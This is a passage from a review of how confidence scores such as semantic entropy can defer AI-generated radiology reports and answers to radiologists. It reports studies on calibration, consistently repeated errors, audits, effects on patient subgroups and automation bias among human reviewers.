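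| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 31 | 3 | 9.7% |

At the strict cut-off, GPT-4o's accuracy nearly tripled, but it answered fewer than one question in ten and still got most of those wrong. GPT-4.1 was slightly less accurate than with no filter. That drop could be chance, since it is based on only 31 answers, but 28 of them were wrong even though the model had given much the same answer nearly every time it was asked.

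On the 206 hospital cases, which are closer to practice, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 45.2% at the strict cut-off, where it answered 126 cases. GPT-4o's rose from 34.0% to 48.3%, but it answered only 29 cases, too few for a statistically significant result. The test was easier than real work because someone had already chosen the most informative slice of each CT or MRI scan. Wienholt and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a radiologist should still verify the answers in safety-critical use.

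The extra computation is affordable for short answers. With GPT-4o, each question costs about $0.72, of which $0.11 is for the 15 answers and $0.61 is for the 210 comparisons between them. If the requests run in parallel, the procedure takes about six seconds, compared with three for a single answer. The original semantic entropy method would need as few as 28 comparisons when all the answers agree. Full reports take much longer, and Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 would need 675 seconds to check entailment among just five sampled reports.

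### Newer models

More recent studies have tested newer models, mostly with simpler scores. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Each model described the image, answered a yes-or-no question about it and suggested possible diagnoses. An output counted as hallucinated if it added or omitted a finding compared with labels taken from the radiologist's report. By this strict standard, 87% of GPT-5.1's descriptions and 96% of Gemini's contained a hallucination.

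The models' stated confidence was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.11 for Gemini. Wang and Li propose using length instead and sending long outputs to a human. A limit of 745 characters, which they chose on the same data, flagged 68.7% of the outputs with hallucinations and 10.7% of those without. Since about 72% of all outputs contained a hallucination, 48% of outputs would skip human review, and 47% of those would still contain a hallucination.

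Length mainly separates yes-or-no answers, which are short and more often right, from long descriptions. Among descriptions alone, length had an AUROC of only 0.645. GPT-5.1's descriptions averaged 2,084 characters, so the length limit would send nearly all of them to a radiologist. The researchers also tried keeping a finding only if at least three of the six models mentioned it. Compared with keeping every finding that any model mentioned, this cut the rate of invented findings from 33% to 5% but raised the rate of missed findings from 12% to 53%.

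Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found that no threshold on stated confidence could keep errors about brain tumours to 5%. They also compared confidence thresholds with a rule that ignores confidence and releases every answer of one kind, such as every "yes, there is a tumour". With an error limit of 20%, the rule could release 51.9% of Gemma-4-12B's answers, compared with 48.3% for the best confidence threshold. For MedGemma-4B, the rule could release 35.2% of answers, while the threshold could release none.

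The choice of patients in the test set can also make a threshold look better or worse than it is. In scans from glioma patients, 70% of slices showed a lesion or treatment-related change, and 17% of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers were wrong. If only 10% of slices had shown one, 81% of its "yes" answers would have been wrong, even with the same ability to recognise lesions. On scans from healthy volunteers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B could have released every answer with an error rate below 20%, although it recognised only 4% of the lesions in the glioma patients.

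*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many answers a hospital could release with a statistical guarantee on the error rate. The study compared nine confidence scores on five general-purpose models and set thresholds with the *Learn then Test* method. One test set, SLAKE, has questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. With an allowed error rate of 20% and about 1,000 labelled questions for calibration, 48% to 55% of the answers from each of the three most accurate models could be released using the best score. A common guarantee for all five models covered only 11.5% of answers. No method could guarantee an error rate of 5% for any useful share of answers.

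Thresholds chosen by simple tuning exceeded the 20% limit on new questions in 14 of 36 combinations of model, score and test set, while guaranteed thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 20. Local training data increased coverage. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used half of 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions to retrain a probe and the other half to set its threshold, coverage for the five models together rose from 6.8% to 37.6%. These guarantees apply to new questions about the same images. For questions about new images, coverage was 30.6% with the retrained probe, while no answers could be released for the five models together using any of the nine original scores.

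### CT reports

No published study seems to have tested deferral on reports that a model writes from CT scans. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) presents a model that reads whole chest and abdominal scans in three dimensions and describes its uncertainty alongside its conclusions. The paper's main results measure how well the model detects abnormalities, and the findings in its reports have an F1 score of 0.592. To use the descriptions of uncertainty for deferral, a hospital would still need to score them and set a threshold.

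Some evidence comes from an easier task, in which a language model rearranges a radiologist's finished report into a standard template. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), residents found unsupported content in 6 of 407 CT reports and 5 of 513 X-ray reports. Each rearranged report had a score for its similarity to the original, and all 11 were in the lowest 30% for their type of scan. Sending the lowest 30% to a human would have caught all of them, though this cut-off is based on hindsight and only 11 errors. Among the 50 CT reports with the lowest similarity, the main error was missing text in 32 and invented text in 3. A system that writes a report from an image can't use this score because it has no original text to compare the report with.

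In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), models checked existing reports for contradictions between the findings and the conclusion and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They mostly answered 5, with or without an instruction to act as a radiologist. This is a common problem with stated confidence, and it means that a threshold on the score could separate very few cases.

### A test that answered the deferred questions

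*Uncertainty-Driven Expert Control* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring overall error. Its system answers questions about medical images and defers the 5% of answers with the highest token entropy. For each deferred question, a program retrieves text about similar images, an expert highlights or corrects the important words, and the model writes a new answer, giving those words extra weight.

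Deferring 5% of questions, chosen by entropy score, raised the score over all questions on three question sets from 82.0% to 84.7%, from 85.2% to 87.8% and from 65.2% to 69.6%. Deferring 5% can add at most 5 percentage points, so many of the deferred answers must have been wrong. The entropy score's AUROC was above 0.8 on each set.

Most of the expert input came from a program rather than a person. For open questions, Liang and colleagues supplied the reference answer as the highlighted text, and for most yes-or-no questions GPT-4 picked out the key words. The experiment therefore estimates the benefit when the expert is nearly always right. With retrieved text but no expert input, the gains were only 0.0, 0.1 and 0.8 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from supplying the answer.

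### Comparing the studies

The table gives one result per model or group of models. Each row shows how much a measure of error changed, but the measures differ, so the rows don't show which method is best.

| Study and model | Output | Score and threshold | Coverage | All outputs | Released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RaDialog | Chest X-ray report | Agreement with ten samples; lowest 20% withheld | 80% | GREEN 0.29 | GREEN 0.32 |
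| Zhang and colleagues, MedVersa | Chest X-ray report | Fewer than two flagged sentences | 73% | 2.5 hallucinated sentences | 1.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, RaDialog | Chest X-ray report | Fewer than two flagged sentences | 71% | 3.1 hallucinated sentences | 2.7 |
| Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4o | Short answer | Semantic entropy up to 0.3 | 47% | 48% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Wienholt and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Short answer | Semantic entropy up to 0.3 | 71% | 45% wrong | 32% wrong |
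| Wang and Li, six models | Descriptions and answers | Length up to 745 characters | 48% | 72% with a hallucination | 47% |
| Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, Gemma-4-12B | Tumour, yes or no | Stated confidence; threshold chosen afterwards | 24% | 36% wrong | At most 10% wrong |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues, five models | Short answer | Token probability; guaranteed threshold | 11.5% | 39% wrong | At most 20% wrong |
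| Liang and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | Short answer | Token entropy; highest 5% deferred | 95% | 18% error | 15% over all questions, after correction |

All of these studies are retrospective. The researchers ran models on stored images and compared the output with existing answers, and no patient's care depended on the result. Only Wienholt and colleagues had people check the answers, while the other studies relied on automatic grading.

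The studies of written reports by Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and Li also share a dataset, MIMIC-CXR. The main tests of ConRad, Conformal Alignment and the related method of Bai and Jin used it too. MIMIC-CXR comes from a single hospital, so a quirk of that hospital's patients or reporting style could affect all the results. The studies' agreement that deferral helps a little is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used data from different hospitals.

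Except for Liang and colleagues, the researchers left deferred cases out of the calculation. Their results therefore don't show the overall error, which also depends on how radiologists answer those cases. For example, at the strict entropy cut-off, 79 of GPT-4o's 334 released answers were wrong, and the other 372 questions would go to a radiologist. The overall error would be 11% if the radiologist answered all of them correctly, 16% if the radiologist got one in ten wrong, and 48% if the radiologist always accepted the model's answer, the same as with no deferral.

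## Which errors pass with high confidence?

If a model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake gets the same low semantic entropy as a right answer, and the system releases it. Farquhar and colleagues do not claim to detect such errors, giving examples such as misconceptions learned from the training data, falsehoods that earn a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Their tests still counted these errors against the method, so its AUROC of 0.790 understates how well it detects mistakes that vary.

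### Ten matching answers, all wrong

Suppose an X-ray shows a little fluid behind the heart, and the hospital asks its model whether there is fluid around the lungs. The model answers ten times, in ten different wordings, that there is none. All ten answers fall into one group, so the entropy is

$$-(1\times\ln 1)=0.$$

A wrong answer with zero entropy passes any threshold that releases any answers, because no answer can have lower entropy. In the invented calibration set of 200 X-rays from the section on calibration, 50 answers had zero entropy and 4 of them were wrong. Even the strictest threshold therefore gives an error rate of 8%, and the hospital can't meet a 5% target without deferring everything. Recalibration doesn't help, because it gives all 50 answers the same probability.

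Drawing more samples does little to reveal an error that the model makes consistently. If the model wrongly reports no fluid in 99% of runs, ten samples will all agree 90% of the time. A hundred samples would include one dissenting answer on average, for an entropy of 0.06 nats, but the same would be true if the model gave a right answer in 99% of runs.

For many other wrong answers, sampling would usually reveal the model's uncertainty. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of their wrong outputs, the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. If samples follow that probability, ten samples would all miss the right answer at most 11% of the time.

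### How often models repeat a mistake

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 samples all had the same meaning as that answer. They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

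| Score | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe on the activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors because the researchers selected them for not varying. The other scores also did worse on these errors, which is more informative because it means that repeated errors are harder to detect from token probabilities and activations too. The probe held up best, but it did worse when its training data came from the other question set.

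Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so repeated errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to general knowledge questions were identical in all ten runs. It proposes training models to give more varied answers when they are unsure. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low entropy at a sampling temperature of 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, than at 1.

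### Missing strict error targets

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether an entropy threshold set for a target error rate achieves that rate. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions rewritten as open-ended ones). Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered each question once at a low temperature and ten times at temperature 1. Another language model judged the answers.

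On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B's entropy was at or near zero for many questions, some answered correctly and others incorrectly. To separate the two, the researchers trained a probe to predict from the model's activations, before it wrote anything, whether its answer would be right. The probe's scores differed considerably among answers with zero entropy, and often indicated a higher risk of error for the wrong ones. A logistic regression then combined the probe's score with the entropy.

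AUROC covers the whole range of scores, so it can look good even if the most confident answers contain too many errors. Phillips and colleagues therefore also measured target calibration error (TCE). For each target error rate $\alpha$, they tuned the threshold on a calibration set and then measured the error rate $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ among released answers in the test set:

$$\mathrm{TCE}=\text{average over }\alpha\text{ of }\bigl|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha\bigr|.$$

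For example, if targets of 5%, 15% and 25% lead to error rates of 12%, 17% and 24%, the gaps are 7, 2 and 1 percentage points, which average to a TCE of 0.033. The study averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. Error rates below the target also add to the TCE. When no answer passes the threshold, the calculation uses the model's error rate over all questions, so a system that safely defers everything gets a bad TCE.

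| Model | TriviaQA: entropy | With probe | BioASQ: entropy | With probe | MedicalQA: entropy | With probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.332 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.197 | 0.389 | 0.598 | 0.374 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.079 | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.061 | 0.196 | 0.532 |

On BioASQ, no threshold on an entropy-based score brought Ministral's error rate down to 15% while still answering a useful share of the questions. With strict error targets, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Adding a probe brought the error rate closer to the target.

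Adding the probe to semantic entropy made the TCE worse in 7 of the 12 cases that Phillips and colleagues tabulate, although they conclude that the probe generally helps. With Qwen on TriviaQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but also raised the TCE from 0.045 to 0.077. The gains were clearer for scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to a score based on token probabilities cut the average TCE from 0.189 to 0.062 on TriviaQA and from 0.278 to 0.158 on BioASQ.

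The combination did worst on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly. Ministral's probe had an AUROC of 0.569 there, barely above chance, and adding it to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. With the probe, Gemma had a TCE of 0.657, the same as a system that releases no answers at any target.

Each test set had only about 150 questions, so at a strict target one or two wrong answers can shift the error rate by several points. The researchers tested only short answers and small models, and they caution that larger models may fail differently. The probe needs labelled answers. The regression that combined the scores used the same training data as the probe, so it may have given the probe too much weight.

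### Does later training make answers less varied?

Developers first produce a base model by training it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer or reason step by step. If this later training makes answers less varied, confidence scores that depend on variation will become less useful.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and used the share of samples with the most common meaning as the confidence score. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated. The researchers' explanation is that training tends to remove gaps between confidence and accuracy because they make text prediction worse. If a base model gave its favourite answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of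 the time, it could predict text better by favouring that answer less. Calibration was no longer reliable after later training, which has other objectives. Base models also lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering.

The size of the effect varies widely. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports the share of questions for which ten samples all fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, this share rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% after later training, but it was only 5.5% for a trained Llama model, 1.0% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu 3. The figures also depend heavily on the grouping method. Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, and grouping them by numerical representations of meaning instead raised the share in the main test from 40% to 79%.

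Less variety can also be a sign of improvement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through its training. The two main versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. On one set of programming tasks, most of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing, but on an instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained when the comparison included only correct answers. Switching off the reasoning step didn't bring the variety back.

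Reasoning also reduces errors but makes the remaining ones harder to spot by sampling. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on one set of exam questions, the probability of a match rose from 0.59 to 0.77.

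Evidence on leading commercial models is mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that graduate students had collected from three OpenAI models. On hard science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached this level of agreement less often, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. In a check on 48 questions, the majority answer was wrong in 36% of high-agreement cases for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement still weakly predicted correctness for every OpenAI model, and some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys.

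*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 and other models on the American law school admission test and concluded that their errors are hard to correct by sampling, but its figures for GPT-5 are more encouraging. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 made about 28 errors in a single run, and taking the majority of five answers corrected 18 of them. If the 7% of questions without unanimous answers had been deferred to humans, at most about 10 errors would have remained in the other 962 answers. That is an error rate of at most about 1%, compared with 2.7% for a single run without deferral.

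Later training makes token entropy less useful for detecting errors in many models, but not useless. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured it in long stories by two models and found an average of 1.28 in passages with contradictions, compared with 1.14 and 1.07 in the full texts. *Absurd World* (2026) found that wrong answers from OpenAI and Google models often had higher entropy than right ones. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026 or radiology reports, so a hospital would have to measure how often its own model repeats a mistake.

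### Checking with a second model

If one model repeats a mistake, another may give a different answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers with those of other models as well as with each other. This need not require more samples, since two answers can be drawn from each of five models instead of ten from one. On short factual questions, the method raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It worked best on questions with one right answer. Disagreement between models is less informative when many different answers can be right, as with summaries, and the same would likely apply to full radiology reports.

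Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The second model seemed to work best when it was larger and from a different family.

This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both accept is

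$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. In one of their tests, Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family, which would raise the figure to 9.8%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would give 8.2%. Two models that each accept only 10% of false claims would both accept 4.2%, even at the higher correlation, so accuracy matters more than having different developers. In some pairings, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

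Estimates of how often models share mistakes differ greatly. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. In a multiple-choice test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Multiple-choice questions offer few ways to be wrong, which explains part of the gap between 9.6% and 87%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Radiology models may share even more errors because so many are trained on MIMIC-CXR.

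A retrieval check compares the text with documents instead of another model's answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) recommends looking up citations, because entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones on questions about them. A hospital could check a statement such as "unchanged since yesterday" against the previous report, but no document can confirm a new finding on today's X-ray. Retrieved text alone hardly helped in Liang and colleagues' test on medical images.

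### New patients, new scanners and random audits

The error rate among released reports can rise even if the model and the threshold stay the same. In the earlier example with an overall error rate of 4.8%, 2% of the reports on healthy lungs and 30% of those on diseased lungs were wrong. If the hospital opens a lung clinic and the share of released reports on diseased lungs rises from 10% to 30%, the error rate rises to 10.4%. The confidence scores may not reveal this increase, because the model can give its mistakes the same high scores as before.

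A new scanner could have a similar effect if it produces a shadow that the model always misreads. Software changes can do more damage. In one of Althoubi's tests, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. If a hospital's model behaved this way, turning on reasoning and keeping the same threshold would release the answers more likely to be wrong.

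The usual remedy is to recalibrate on local cases, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* advises for any new mix of questions. This requires recent labelled cases, including high-confidence ones, which deferral doesn't supply. The hospital can fill this gap by having a radiologist check a random sample of released reports against the images. This can catch confident errors because reports are selected regardless of their confidence scores.

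Small audits are slow to detect a change. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, and the hospital sets its alarm to go off by mistake in about 4% of months.

| Reports audited per month | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of detecting the rise in the first month |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 38% |
| 200 | 16 | 86% |

These figures assume the auditor finds every error. Auditing 200 reports also uses some of the time that deferral saves, so a small department may have to accept slower detection.

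If the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the hospital needs a new score, such as one from a probe retrained on local data. Such retraining helped a great deal in tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues.

### Unequal effects across patient groups

A confidence threshold can improve the average result while making it worse for some patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets, including chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain such fluid through a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose disease may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

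Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube, and the classifier gets 50 of them right. The missing tube makes it confident in 40 of its 50 wrong answers, but in only 20 of its 50 right ones. With a high threshold, the system releases only the 60 confident answers, and 20 of those are right. Accuracy for this group falls from 50% to 33%, even if it rises for everyone else.

In the study, average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers deferred more cases. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily on one dataset, of hair colour in photographs, and went up and down on three others, including the X-rays. On the fifth, a language task, deferring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. The experiments used classifiers, but a model that writes reports can learn the same shortcut. Wang and colleagues' uncertainty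 score was nearly useless for patients with a pneumothorax, which suggests that written reports have a similar problem.

Jones and colleagues' remedy was to train the classifier to perform about equally well in every group before deferring anything. Deferral then improved accuracy in all groups. This training requires a record of each patient's group, but hospitals don't always keep one or know in advance which groups matter.

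A hospital that can't retrain its model could still check the error rate in each group and set separate thresholds. For a 5% error limit, it would need at least 59 released reports from each group, with no errors, and these could take a long time to collect for a rare condition.

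## Do human reviewers catch the errors they are sent?

A threshold can only send a doubtful draft to a radiologist, who still has to notice the mistake. A review that misses it takes time without preventing harm.

### 1,000 reports with 100 serious errors

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, and 100 of them contain a serious error. The system defers the 200 reports with the lowest confidence to radiologists, and these include 50 of the errors. The radiologists correct 40 and miss 10. The other 50 errors are in the 800 released reports, so 60 errors reach the treating doctors. If radiologists reviewed all 1,000 reports and still corrected 80% of the errors, 20 would reach the treating doctors.

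The residual error $h$ in this example is 10 out of 200, or 5%, and the overall error is 6%. Perfect reviewers would lower the overall error only to 5%, because they don't see the 50 errors in the released reports.

Deferral uses the radiologists' time well. They correct one error for every five reports in the first 200 reviews, but would correct one for every twenty in the other 800. The table shows how many errors remain at different levels of reviewer care.

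| Share of errors that reviewers correct | Errors left if they review 200 reports | Errors left if they review all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55 | 10 |
| 80% | 60 | 20 |
| 60% | 70 | 40 |
| 40% | 80 | 60 |
| 20% | 90 | 80 |

If radiologists are equally careful either way, full review leaves fewer errors than deferral. But they may be less careful under full review. With the same working hours, a radiologist would have a fifth as much time for each report, and would find an error in one draft out of ten instead of one out of four, which may make it harder to stay alert. If the share of errors corrected fell from 80% to 40%, full review would leave 60 errors, the same as deferral, and below 40% it would leave more.

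The break-even point depends on the confidence score. Deferral leaves fewer errors than full review when the share of all errors that are in the deferred reports, multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers correct, exceeds the share of all errors that reviewers would correct under full review. If a better score put 80 of the 100 errors into the 200 deferred reports, the break-even point would rise from 40% to 64%.

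### Editing drafts with planted errors

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in draft reports to test how well readers corrected them. They used 20 chest CT scans and three readers, one radiologist and two residents. GPT-4 wrote each draft by inserting the original report's findings into a standard template. For half of the scans, it also introduced one to three errors, such as an invented or missing finding. Each reader edited drafts for ten scans and started from a normal template for the other ten. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

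The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. Reports averaged 0.38 significant errors with the template and 0.27 with a draft, or about 11 errors in 29 reports and 8 in 30. The difference in errors is not statistically significant, and the sample is too small to rule out that drafts raise the error rate by half.

The paper doesn't give the share of planted errors that the readers corrected, but its totals allow a rough estimate. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so there were at least that many planted errors, and only about 8 significant errors of any origin were left at the end. The readers probably corrected at least half of the planted errors, unless many were too minor to count as significant. Four of the authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, which one of them co-founded.

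### Drafts in daily use

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted reports in live clinical use at a system of 12 hospitals. Radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. They spent an average of 159.8 seconds on each X-ray, compared with 189.2 seconds on matching X-rays they had read before they had the drafts. Their edits to a typical chest report amounted to about three words for every ten in the draft, and to about six for other X-rays, so they weren't simply signing what they received.

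Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft, and found no significant difference in accuracy. The raters all agreed on only 61% of the reports, so the test could have missed a small difference. The radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of an equal number written without them. These corrections cover only the errors that someone noticed. The study wasn't randomised, and the radiologists served as their own controls.

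The same group later tested drafts for CT scans. *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the drafts saved 5.7 minutes per scan, again with no difference in the rate of corrections.

Drafts alone save much less time than deferral would, and nearly all of the extra saving from deferral comes from reports that no radiologist reads. At the speeds in the X-ray study, radiologists need about 53 hours for 1,000 reports without drafts and 44 hours with them. If they reviewed only 200 of the drafts, they would need about 9 hours, or somewhat more because doubtful cases are probably slower to read.

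The largest gain in accuracy comes from figures that Aidoc, a radiology AI company, announced on 30 November 2026 for its own drafting tool, First Read (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026). Independent radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved First Read. They looked for discrepancies, meaning disagreements with the report that were likely to matter clinically.

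| Examination | Discrepancies without First Read | Discrepancies with First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |

That is 20 fewer discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 fewer per 1,000 chest X-ray reports. A draft could produce this gain by mentioning findings that the radiologist would otherwise have overlooked. But unless use of the tool was randomized, the difference could also come from the radiologists or the cases. Aidoc calls the study preliminary. There seems to be no published paper or separate statement of funding, so the results are best treated as the company's own. First Read is still investigational, although Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) reports that the FDA has given it a status meant to speed up review.

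Both the X-ray study and Aidoc's compare final reports written with and without AI. This is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy a drafting tool, but it doesn't measure the share of a draft's errors that radiologists correct, which the calculation with 1,000 reports requires.

### The September 2026 review

Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies from the peer-reviewed literature up to May 2026. The AI wrote on its own in 66 of them, and a clinician worked with the AI's text while drafting in only 15. They judged the risk of bias to be low in none of the studies, moderate in 15, high in 72 and serious in 14. They couldn't combine any results because the studies measured such different things, and they rated the certainty of the evidence on safety and workload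 as very low.

In one large study in the review, readers judged chest X-ray reports written by an AI and by radiologists. Each percentage is a share of 8,580 ratings, many of which concern the same reports.

| Judgement | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Reported a finding that wasn't there | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The AI was nearly as good as the radiologists, but readers rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' own reports (last column). That second result matters as much for deferral, because even a reviewer who ignores the draft and writes a new report will leave some errors, at least in the judgment of other readers.

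Drafts don't always save effort either. In one study in the review, AI assistance cut the time to read a brain MRI scan from 61 to 53 seconds. But in another, where a model drafted the concluding section of reports from the findings, readers took 18.3 seconds to edit its text, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline, and changed 12.3 words instead of 5.7.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also be less accurate with a machine's suggestion than without it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a suggestion without enough checking. The clearest numbers come from mammography, where an AI marks suspicious areas on the image instead of writing text.

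Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers assess 60 mammography cases, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The tool failed to mark a cancer in 14 of the cases. In those cases, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

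Eye tracking showed that on the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. These changes are statistically significant but tiny, so they can hardly account for the whole drop. Some readers may have looked at the unmarked cancer and decided that it was harmless.

On 14 cases that the AI had marked wrongly, readers' median specificity (the share they correctly left alone) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. Readers may have become less willing to call patients back in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity together. The study can't rule this out because every reader worked without AI first. The cases were also chosen to include many AI mistakes, so the 32-point drop applies to cancers the AI misses, not to screening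 as a whole.

If reviewers of generated reports behaved the same way, deferral would lose much of its value. Suppose the 50 errors among the 200 deferred reports are all missing findings. Reviewers who worked from the images alone and found 71% of them would leave about 65 errors in the whole batch of 1,000. Reviewers who saw the drafts and found 39% would leave about 80. This is only an illustration, because a missing mark on a mammogram may affect readers differently from a missing sentence in a report.

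An earlier experiment on mammograms, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), found an even larger effect. Readers rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, and an AI suggested a category. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, reports that readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy depended on their experience, as the second column below shows. The other columns come from *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Those columns show the share of ratings that correctly called a scan unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

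| Readers' experience | Mammograms: right despite a wrong suggestion | Brain scans: "unremarkable" without AI | Brain scans: "unremarkable" with a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

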